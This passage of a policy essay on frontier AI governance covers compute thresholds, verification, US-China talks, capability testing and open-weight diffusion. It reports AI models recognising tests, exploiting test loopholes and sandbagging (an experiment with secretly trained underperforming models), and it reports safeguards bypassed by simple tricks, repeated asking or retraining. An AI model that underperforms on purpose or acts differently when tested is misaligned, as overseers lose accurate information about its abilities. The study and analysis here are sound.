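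Changes in AI development have also made the scheme harder to apply. One of Shavit's defences against forgery was to make developers commit to their training data in advance. He could not see how to do this for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and produces much of its data during training. Developers now use far more reinforcement learning than they did in 2023. If governments want to slow AI systems that do AI research, they will also need to monitor chips that run models. Shavit thought similar snapshots might work for this, but he did not develop the idea.

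### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments created no international inspectorate for AI. In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It recommends eleven practices, including testing before release and reporting on a model's limits. The same month, the UN Secretary-General appointed a 39-member advisory body on AI. Its final report, in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel and regular talks between governments, but not a new agency with powers over AI.

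At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union declared that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and said they would study the risks and cooperate on policy. They did not commit to passing laws or allowing inspections. The summit's most lasting product was a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, now called the *International AI Safety Report*, which fills much of the role that Ho and colleagues proposed for their commission.

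At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies committed to more than governments did. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. That November, nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models and study their risks. The institutes have run joint tests and compared methods, and this work could eventually supply the standards a certification scheme needs. The network cannot demand access to a model, and China has not joined it.

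The emphasis then shifted from safety to growth. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American government removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute that June, and the international network of such institutes did the same in December. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. That was more than had signed at Bletchley, but the New Delhi declaration is voluntary and focuses less on catastrophic risk.

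| Agreement | Participants | What it binds them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | G7 governments, addressing developers | Nothing; developers choose whether to follow it |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Nothing enforceable; they intend to study risks and cooperate |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Publish a safety framework and respect its limits, without legal penalties |
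| Network of safety institutes, 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | Nothing; members share methods and run joint tests |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Countries that ratify it | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used; national security is exempt |
| Paris and New Delhi declarations, 2025 and 2026 | About 60 and more than 80 countries | Nothing enforceable |
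| UN scientific panel, 2025 | 40 experts | Report on the evidence; governments need not act on it |
| US-China incident channel, 2026 | The United States and China | Set up the channel and hold talks; no published duty to report any particular incident |

The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty in the table, and it was not written for frontier models. The advisory body's report led to the UN panel, and the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

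### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries, have begun to discuss AI directly. President Biden's officials held one round of AI talks with China in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when both leaders agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

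Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue and an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' summaries, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's term "super intelligence".

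If escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might think the United States had attacked, and a quick call over such a channel could prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, after the Cuban missile crisis. A warning also reveals far fewer secrets than an inspection. But the government sending it has to admit an embarrassing failure to a rival, and can only warn about what its companies have noticed and reported.

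EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that trade negotiators were now coordinating most of the AI talks. This gives the dialogue an established route, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it.

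Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement goes beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how the other could verify compliance.

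Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, in July 2026. If the United States forms its own group, two sets of standards may become entrenched before anyone tries to combine them.

### Would great powers let inspectors in?

Past arms control agreements give some reason to think that the United States and China might open their AI laboratories to each other, though many people assume they never would. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors were stationed outside each other's missile plants for 13 years. The later START treaties allowed each side to inspect the other's missiles at short notice. The United States and China both accept international inspections of commercial chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

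The ban on biological weapons is a discouraging precedent for an AI agreement. The convention that banned them in the 1970s provided no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years after joining. When negotiators drafted an inspection system in 2001, the United States rejected it, arguing that inspectors would endanger companies' trade secrets and still miss violations. American officials could make the same argument against inspecting AI laboratories.

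Limits on missiles were easier to verify than limits on frontier AI would be, because inspectors could count missiles without learning how to build them. A frontier data centre is as hard to hide as a missile base, but its most important contents are software, which an inspector cannot judge by looking at the building. Even the missile inspections between the United States and Russia stopped in 2020, during the pandemic, and never resumed. The last treaty that provided for them expired in February 2026. China has never let foreigners inspect its nuclear arsenal.

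The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate, which is too slow for a technology that changes every few months. Governments could agree sooner on a system for certifying national regulators, because it would keep foreign inspectors out of the laboratories. But each government would have to trust the others' regulators. Aviation regulators have little reason to cover up faults in planes that their own citizens fly in, but an AI regulator might well cover up faults in a model its government hopes to win a war with.

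Shavit's scheme is meant to let inspectors count chips in data centres, much as they count missiles at bases, without seeing inside the model. By tracking chips, a government could learn roughly how many new ones a rival owns and where they are. It could not be sure what the rival had trained on them until there is a reliable way to detect forged training records.

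## Can regulators tell which models are dangerous?

Chip inspectors could find out how much computing a developer had used, but not whether the resulting model was dangerous. Regulators have to choose a few models to examine, often before their developers have finished training them, and then judge how dangerous those models are.

### Why the 2023 proposals counted operations

The main numerical trigger in the 2023 proposals was training compute. The reasoning goes back to 2020, when Jared Kaplan and several colleagues found that a language model's average error falls smoothly as its developer adds compute. A model trained with far more compute than any before it will therefore probably be more capable, and may have abilities nobody has tested for.

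Compute is also one of the few things a regulator can know about a model before it is trained. A developer has to secure the chips before training starts, so it knows roughly how many operations it will use, and officials can check its figure against the data centre's records. Software can be sent by email, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that chips are easier to detect and withhold.

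For most language models, a simple approximation gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, or about six in all. Suppose Northgate trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The total is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Training the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released with open weights in July 2024, took about as many operations.

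Northgate's model is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations, so European law presumes that it poses systemic risk. It is below the threshold of 10^26 in the American executive order. California adopted that threshold in 2025, after President Trump had revoked the order, so the model is not a frontier model under California law. Northgate would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to cross the California threshold. Researchers know of no change in what models can do at either threshold.

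Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only the ones in use. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. By the formula, training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. V3 was still stronger than the original GPT-4, which the research group Epoch AI estimates took about six times as much compute.

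### The dispute over compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, had made this kind of comparison central to *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She pointed out that Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with more than twenty times as many parameters. By the formula above, the smaller model took about a fifth of the compute. Hooker called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026) and expected fixed thresholds to fail. She complained that governments had never justified the numbers they chose. She preferred thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk.

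*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) accepts that compute is an imperfect guide to danger but defends it as a first filter, to be followed by closer examination. Doctors use age in much the same way when they decide whom to screen for cancer. Age is a poor guide to whether a particular patient is ill, but it costs nothing to check, and it lets doctors reserve expensive scans for the people most likely to need them. Heim and Koessler think it is misguided to argue over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, since regulators can use compute thresholds to decide which models to assess against capability thresholds.

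The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because both would have governments update the thresholds. A crude threshold is much easier to defend if the developer of a model that crosses it only has to test the model and report the results, since catching a harmless model by mistake then wastes some staff time. If crossing the threshold is illegal, as under Miotti and Wasil's proposed cap, the same mistake means losing a useful product.

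Even a mere filter has to catch the dangerous models, but Hooker's examples suggest that this one may not. Similarly, screening only people over 50 would be a serious mistake if the disease began to affect people at 30.

### What has happened to the lines since

Dangerous models could fall below a fixed compute threshold because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved roughly every eight months since 2012, though the true figure could be between five and fourteen months. At the eight-month rate, the requirement falls tenfold in a little over two years. A developer in early 2026 would then have needed 10^25 operations to match what took 10^26 when President Biden signed his order.

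Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it work longer on each answer. A model with 400 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10^11 operations to produce one token. If it writes a million tokens of reasoning on a problem, it uses 8 × 10^17 operations, about one 45-millionth of the compute used to train it. That amount is negligible next to either threshold, and it would not count under a law that measures training compute, but the extra reasoning can let the model solve a problem it would otherwise fail to solve.

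*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this threatens the whole approach, because people could make a model below the training threshold as powerful as those above it by using more compute to run it. The paper reproduces results from the ARC Prize, a contest of reasoning puzzles, in which scores were still rising after a 10,000-fold increase in this kind of compute. But a model of GPT-4's generation would probably have wasted most of a 100,000-fold increase, since developers had not yet worked out how to train models to reason at such length. The paper considers adding a lower training threshold for systems that people run with a great deal of compute. However, whether a model was covered would then depend on how people used it, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot know.

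Developers can also stay under a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model picks up much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as the developer of a new one only if the changes take more than a third of the original compute, so most fine-tuning falls below that limit. California's law adds any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). This stops a developer from avoiding the threshold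 by splitting one large training run into several small ones, but it does not address distillation, because the small model is new.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine several of these techniques in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* but still want to keep the thresholds, which they call "simple and clean, albeit imprecise".

Critics have also predicted the opposite problem, that the thresholds will catch too many models for a regulator to study closely. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would be above that threshold by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10^26, with the number growing faster each year.

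A disclosure by Anthropic in December 2026 makes the first failure look more urgent, at least for the American threshold. The company said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that pushed the frontier of capability, used no more than 10^26 operations, and that many used "considerably less". The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, added that an Anthropic employee had confirmed that these totals include reinforcement learning. Another user replied that the company's largest models may well be above the threshold, which is consistent with the word "most". But if the disclosure is right, some of the world's best models fall below a threshold that no model had reached in 2023. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers them.

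backslashN thought this was very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, and it does weaken them. If 10^26 operations are no longer necessary for a frontier model, inspectors have to look for smaller training runs, and Shavit's calculations showed how quickly the number of inspections then grows.

### Other ways to draw the line

A government can lower the threshold. Section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes in light of technological developments and international standards. The European Commission can change its own threshold, and can also declare that a model below it poses systemic risk. These powers help with gradual change, provided officials learn about a dangerous small model before the public does.

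A relative threshold would rise automatically as the largest training runs grew. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year, which a small agency could manage. But such a rule would select models by their size relative to the largest run rather than by how dangerous they are. If a model could help someone make a virus in 2026, an equally capable one will be no safer in 2029, when it may be far too small for the rule to cover.

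Heim and Koessler see more promise in "effective compute", which adjusts the total for better methods. If a developer's methods are four times as efficient as those of 2023, a training run of 10^25 operations counts as 4 × 10^25. Anthropic's first safety framework used this measure to decide when to repeat its tests. A law that used it would require somebody to determine how efficient each company's methods are, and companies guard those methods closely.

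Some legislators also consider how much money a developer makes or spends. California imposes its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. A legislative committee had earlier proposed a threshold of $100 million to spare smaller start-ups, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A Michigan bill set no compute threshold and covered any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, reports in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

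Accountants can easily check revenue and spending, and a rich company can afford to comply, so a company's finances are a sensible basis for deciding who should bear the cost of a rule. They are a poor way to find dangerous models, because revenue measures only how much a company sells. In April 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded by Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion, although it had no product.

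Regulators could instead regulate models that show dangerous abilities in tests. This targets the danger directly, but they would have to test every model to find out which ones to regulate, and the most informative tests take weeks and involve dozens of people. Nor can they test a model before it is trained. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to start with a filter that is easier to apply.

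### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring something between compute and dangerous abilities. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from one process, learning to predict a very large body of text, and that developers should compare how far each has progressed in it.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in text it has not seen before. The more probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, the lower its perplexity. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss. Stanciuc reported that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that the company's newest models score under 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%,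 and the newest models give it at least 45%.

Pachocki associates this seemingly small improvement with the entire advance from the first ChatGPT to models that prove new theorems. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when the score reaches 0.68 to 0.70, at which point a model would typically give the right token a probability of about one half. He says he does not know what those capabilities will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they have reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

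A major advantage of the proposal over compute thresholds is that developers cannot get under the limit by training more efficiently. If a developer finds a method that needs a tenth of the compute, its training total falls but its model's perplexity does not get worse. This would matter even more if AI systems began to discover such methods by themselves.

Jared Kaplan answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praises Pachocki for publishing the figures, publishes Anthropic's own, and calls loss an excellent research tool, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), sets out these drawbacks with his numbers.

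His main objection is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, which should make it the more advanced model, but it scores 137 and o3 scores 149. A limit on loss set between the two would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

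Kaplan also thinks a developer could easily make its reported loss look worse without weakening the model. If a rule limited only the first stage of training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement-learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of its recent incidents.

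The comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5 is hard to rebut. The capability scores come from Anthropic, but few people who used both models would dispute the ranking. Both models are also OpenAI's, so Kaplan cannot have picked the comparison to flatter Claude.

OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code, according to the German site KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Other companies cannot run the same test unless OpenAI shares that code, and if it did, they could train on it, which would ruin the test. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, adds that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one company's software cuts it into 20 tokens and the other's into 30. The second model's average loss per token will be a third lower, so it will look closer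 to the limit although it is no better. Manheim says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Claude look more advanced than it is. Scoring models per character on an agreed set of secret texts would solve both problems, but an outsider would have to keep the texts and run the test.

Pachocki and Kaplan hold similar views. Pachocki had asked for "other measurements" from the start, and Kaplan would keep loss and also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Neither has explained which measurement should take priority when the measurements conflict, as they did for o3. Two of Kaplan's additions also depend on tests for dangerous abilities, so regulators would have to trust those tests even to set the threshold.

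### How testers look for dangerous abilities

The standard account of such tests is *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and non-profits. It distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do great harm, for example by hacking computers or manipulating people, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to. A model with dangerous capabilities could still be fairly safe if it reliably refused to misuse them, but the paper advises treating any model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm in the wrong hands.

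To run a capability evaluation, testers start with a way the model might cause a disaster and work out which steps the model could help with. They turn these into tasks that are safe to try, and decide in advance what result would be alarming. Then they do everything they can to get the model to succeed, because they want to measure its best performance rather than its average. The result should affect whether the developer continues training, how it protects the weights and whether it releases the model.

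The most realistic evaluations include people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model and some without. Anthropic ran a test of this kind on Claude Opus 4, and participants with the model wrote far better plans than those without it.

Someone with a good plan still has to make the weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with or without AI models. The tasks resembled the steps in making a virus. About 5% of those with the models and 7% of those without completed the central tasks, so the models made no measurable difference. But people with AI did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, and so few people completed the whole sequence that the trial could have missed a modest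 benefit.

This experiment is the best of its kind, and it suggests that written tests can make a model look more dangerous than it is. It also shows that such experiments take too long for regulators to rely on them when approving new models. The novices did their work in the summer of 2025, but the results appeared in February 2026, after the companies had released stronger models.

### Why a failed search proves little

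Testers can't prove that a model is unable to do something, however many times it fails, though a single success proves that it can. Suppose Northgate's testers give the model a dangerous task 300 times and it fails every time. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts would still fail 300 times in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. The testers can be fairly confident that the success rate is below 1%, but they can't conclude that it is zero. If the rate is just under 1%, a criminal who might need only one success could expect several in 1,000 attempts.

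This calculation also overstates what the tests show, because it covers only the method the testers used. Someone who words the task differently, connects the model to better software, trains it a little further or gives it more time to think may get a much higher success rate. A short prompt brought out GPT-3's hidden skill in reasoning, but nobody found that prompt until well after the model's launch. A developer's testers may have a few weeks, and outside testers often have less time and more limited access. After release, millions of users can keep looking for years, with tools that did not exist during testing.

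Testers can reduce the problem. They can train a copy of the model on the dangerous task to see how good it could become, or leave a margin by requiring safeguards well before the model's abilities reach an alarming level. They can also use deliberately easy tests. If a model cannot answer basic questions about growing viruses, it could hardly guide a novice through the whole process.

But easy tests stop being useful as models improve. Understanding AI describes this happening to MMLU, a well-known exam for language models. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. That is close to the practical maximum, which is about 93% because roughly 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Companies then stopped reporting the scores. Similarly, once every frontier model passes an easy test of dangerous knowledge, testers can no longer use it to show that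 any of them is safe, and have to run slow and expensive trials with people instead.

### When models recognise the test

Testing for dangerous abilities assumes that the model performs as well as it can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. It also warns more generally that test results before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave afterwards. Pachocki expects the next generation of models to be better at recognising tests and harder to audit by today's methods.

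In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and their collaborators measured how well testers can detect a model that hides its abilities. One team prepared five models and secretly trained some of them to underperform in certain conditions. A second team tried to identify which ones, but could not do so reliably. Briefly training the models on correct answers brought out the hidden abilities, but it also improved the other models, so the testers could not use it alone to tell which models had been underperforming on purpose.

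This result is better news for regulators than it first appears, because finding out what a model can do matters more than catching it underperforming. But the testers needed permission to train the model and correct answers to train it on. Outside testers seldom have that permission, and correct answers may not exist for tasks that no human has done. Researchers had also trained the models in the experiment to underperform, so it does not show how often models underperform without such training.

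Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety research, concluded that capability evaluations were not on track for the role companies and governments expected of them. That is a fair assessment of their ability to prove a model safe, but they have been more useful for warning of possible danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies had decided in advance to treat such uncertainty as a reason for caution.

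If this continues, developers will soon be unable to rule out dangerous abilities in any frontier model, and the tests will no longer separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Regulators would then have to judge the safeguards instead. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute said its experts had found ways round the safeguards of every system they had tested. But defeating one model's protections against biological misuse took them more than seven hours, compared with ten minutes for a model released six months earlier. Safeguards can evidently improve fast when a company works on them. Once a model's weights are public, though, anyone who has them can remove the safeguards.

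### What each position stands to lose

These weaknesses count more against a cap on training, which is simply a threshold, than against liability or rules for uses, which need no threshold for frontier models.

| Position | If thresholds miss dangerous models | If tests miss dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or cap | Developers reach the forbidden level without breaking the rule | The cap still holds, but nobody can tell when to lift it |
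| Licensing | A dangerous model needs no licence | Officials approve it, and the public trusts their approval |
| Baseline rules | Officials may never hear of the model | Officials receive honest but falsely reassuring reports |
| Voluntary commitments | Little, since companies choose which models to test | A promise to add safeguards or stop never takes effect |
| Rules for uses | Nothing | Little, except where a regulator relies on the developer's tests |
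| Liability | Nothing | A careful developer may escape paying under a negligence rule |
| International agreements | Countries obey a limit on compute and still race each other | No country can verify a rule about abilities |

Licensing is the most vulnerable proposal because it depends on both steps. Supporters of a pause can reply that unreliable tests are the reason developers should stop, but the same uncertainty leaves them with no way to tell when the pause should end. A missed ability does less damage to baseline rules, provided officials treat a passed test as provisional and developers have to report what users discover later.

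Better evidence could settle much of this. To judge compute thresholds, researchers would need a record of how much compute went into each notable model and what independent testers later found the model could do. The EU's threshold would be working if nearly every model with dangerous abilities turned out to be above 10^25 operations. If several were below it, governments would need another trigger, even an imperfect one. Companies usually keep their compute totals secret, so outsiders learned a lot from Anthropic's disclosure.

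Before each release, testers could write down what they believe the model cannot do, and a year later somebody could check the list against what users had managed. Governments could also repeat the British experiment with stronger models and with testers who have only the access that a regulator would have. A licensing office could reasonably rely on testers if they were seldom wrong by much, but it should not certify a model as safe based on tests alone if users regularly got far more out of models than testers had.

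*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says governments face an "evidence dilemma" in the meantime. If they act early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report recommends using the first laws to gather evidence, by making companies disclose how they manage risks and giving public bodies the power to check. It adds that California still needs stronger independent testers to do this.

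## Can rules hold when similar models are built or released elsewhere?

Even a perfect test cannot protect people from a model that its developer never submits. Critics in 2023 gave three reasons to expect such models. First, training keeps getting cheaper, so more people will be able to build a dangerous model. Second, developers publish their models' weights or have them stolen, so most people will not need to build one. Third, foreign rivals will not obey US or EU rules. These claims apply over different timescales and count against different proposals, though critics often combined them into a single argument that regulation is futile.

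### How quickly an old capability gets cheap

Kapoor and Narayanan based their case against licensing mainly on falling training costs. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* points out that training an image-recognition model to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. It also estimates that Falcon, one of the best open models of mid-2023, cost less than $1 million to train. They concluded that licensing would gain regulators a few years at most.

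The cost of a fixed capability falls because researchers find methods that need fewer operations, and because chipmakers sell more operations per dollar. Better methods halve the compute required about every eight months, on the estimate given in the previous section. Epoch AI has also estimated that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 30% more computing each year. The two savings multiply:

yearly fall in cost ≈ 2^(12/8) × 1.3 ≈ 2.83 × 1.3 ≈ 3.7-fold

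At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train will cost $10 million after 21 months and $1 million after three and a half years. Only a few companies could spend $100 million on one model in 2023, but hundreds could spend $10 million, and thousands of firms and universities could spend $1 million. Because the eight-month figure is uncertain, the fall to $1 million could take about two and a half to five and a half years, so Kapoor and Narayanan's "few years" was a good guess.

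The calculation covers only the final training run. Spending on salaries and failed experiments does not fall as fast, so catching up could take longer. But followers can also move much faster than the formula implies. Epoch AI gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150 on an index that combines many benchmarks, and estimates its training compute at 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 with about a tenth as much training compute. The GPT-5 compute estimate is speculative, and the margins of error on the two scores overlap. Even so, at the eight-month rate, the compute needed would have fallen by less than half over that period, so Moonshot probably benefited from coming second.

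The cost of staying at the frontier is rising because the leading companies spend their savings on more computing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A start-up with $10 million can therefore match the leaders of two years ago but remain far behind today's. Falcon was cheap but much weaker than GPT-4, so its price was not evidence that a frontier model had become affordable.

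A regulator can supervise frontier models for as long as only a few companies can afford to build them, but it cannot confine a particular ability, such as skill at growing viruses, to those companies for more than a few years.

### What happens once the weights are public

In practice the limit is months rather than years, because someone publishes a comparable model long before most people could afford to train one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, matches each open model to the first publicly available closed model that scored as well. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. This lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

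Open models were further behind in 2023. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gave Meta's Llama 2 a combined score of 39.9 on four tests, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and found that open models did not close that gap until July 2024.

The size of the lag depends heavily on the test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that one widely used index ranked the model second, behind Claude Opus 5.5, when Moonshot first offered it to customers in October. By contrast, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide to real ability.

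For catastrophic risk, the lag in dangerous abilities matters more than the lag in general ones. Researchers have measured it best for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Barry found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of four to seven months for that summer's open models, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate hacking tasks, and the seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which require planning many steps ahead.

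Once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer recall the model, screen requests or ban customers. The main remaining protection is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which users can undo with a little more training.

Users often don't even need to retrain the model. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

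Running a published model is also cheap. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the frontier models of a year earlier.

### What a few months are worth

The best test of a delay began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important programs. Within five months of the announcement, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider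 similarly capable.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the model's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Simple tricks still got past those safeguards in 64–100% of tests by Fasano and colleagues. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but a better result for the safeguards would hardly have mattered once anyone could retrain the model.

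Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that restricting closed models no longer keeps their abilities from criminals. That is true after the first few months, but calling the debate moot goes too far, because defenders found thousands of flaws while they were ahead of criminals.

Finding a flaw helps only if the repair reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied repairs that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from the repairs to the flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Someone who just opened a malicious web page could have had files and saved passwords stolen. A five-month head start therefore helps most with software that updates itself within days, and much less at a hospital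 that takes a year to replace an old system.

Nathan Lambert, who has defended open models, began to doubt his position after a wave of serious security flaws that people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he nevertheless suspects that much of the activity is people hurrying to repair the internet. More reports of flaws can mean that attackers are winning or that defenders are looking harder, and the number of reports doesn't show which.

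A few months would probably help less against biological weapons, because vaccines take longer to develop than software fixes. Governments could at least require DNA companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences. But Koonin warns that AI may design ones that screening against today's databases would miss, so the screening would need constant updating.

### Do rules hand the lead to China?

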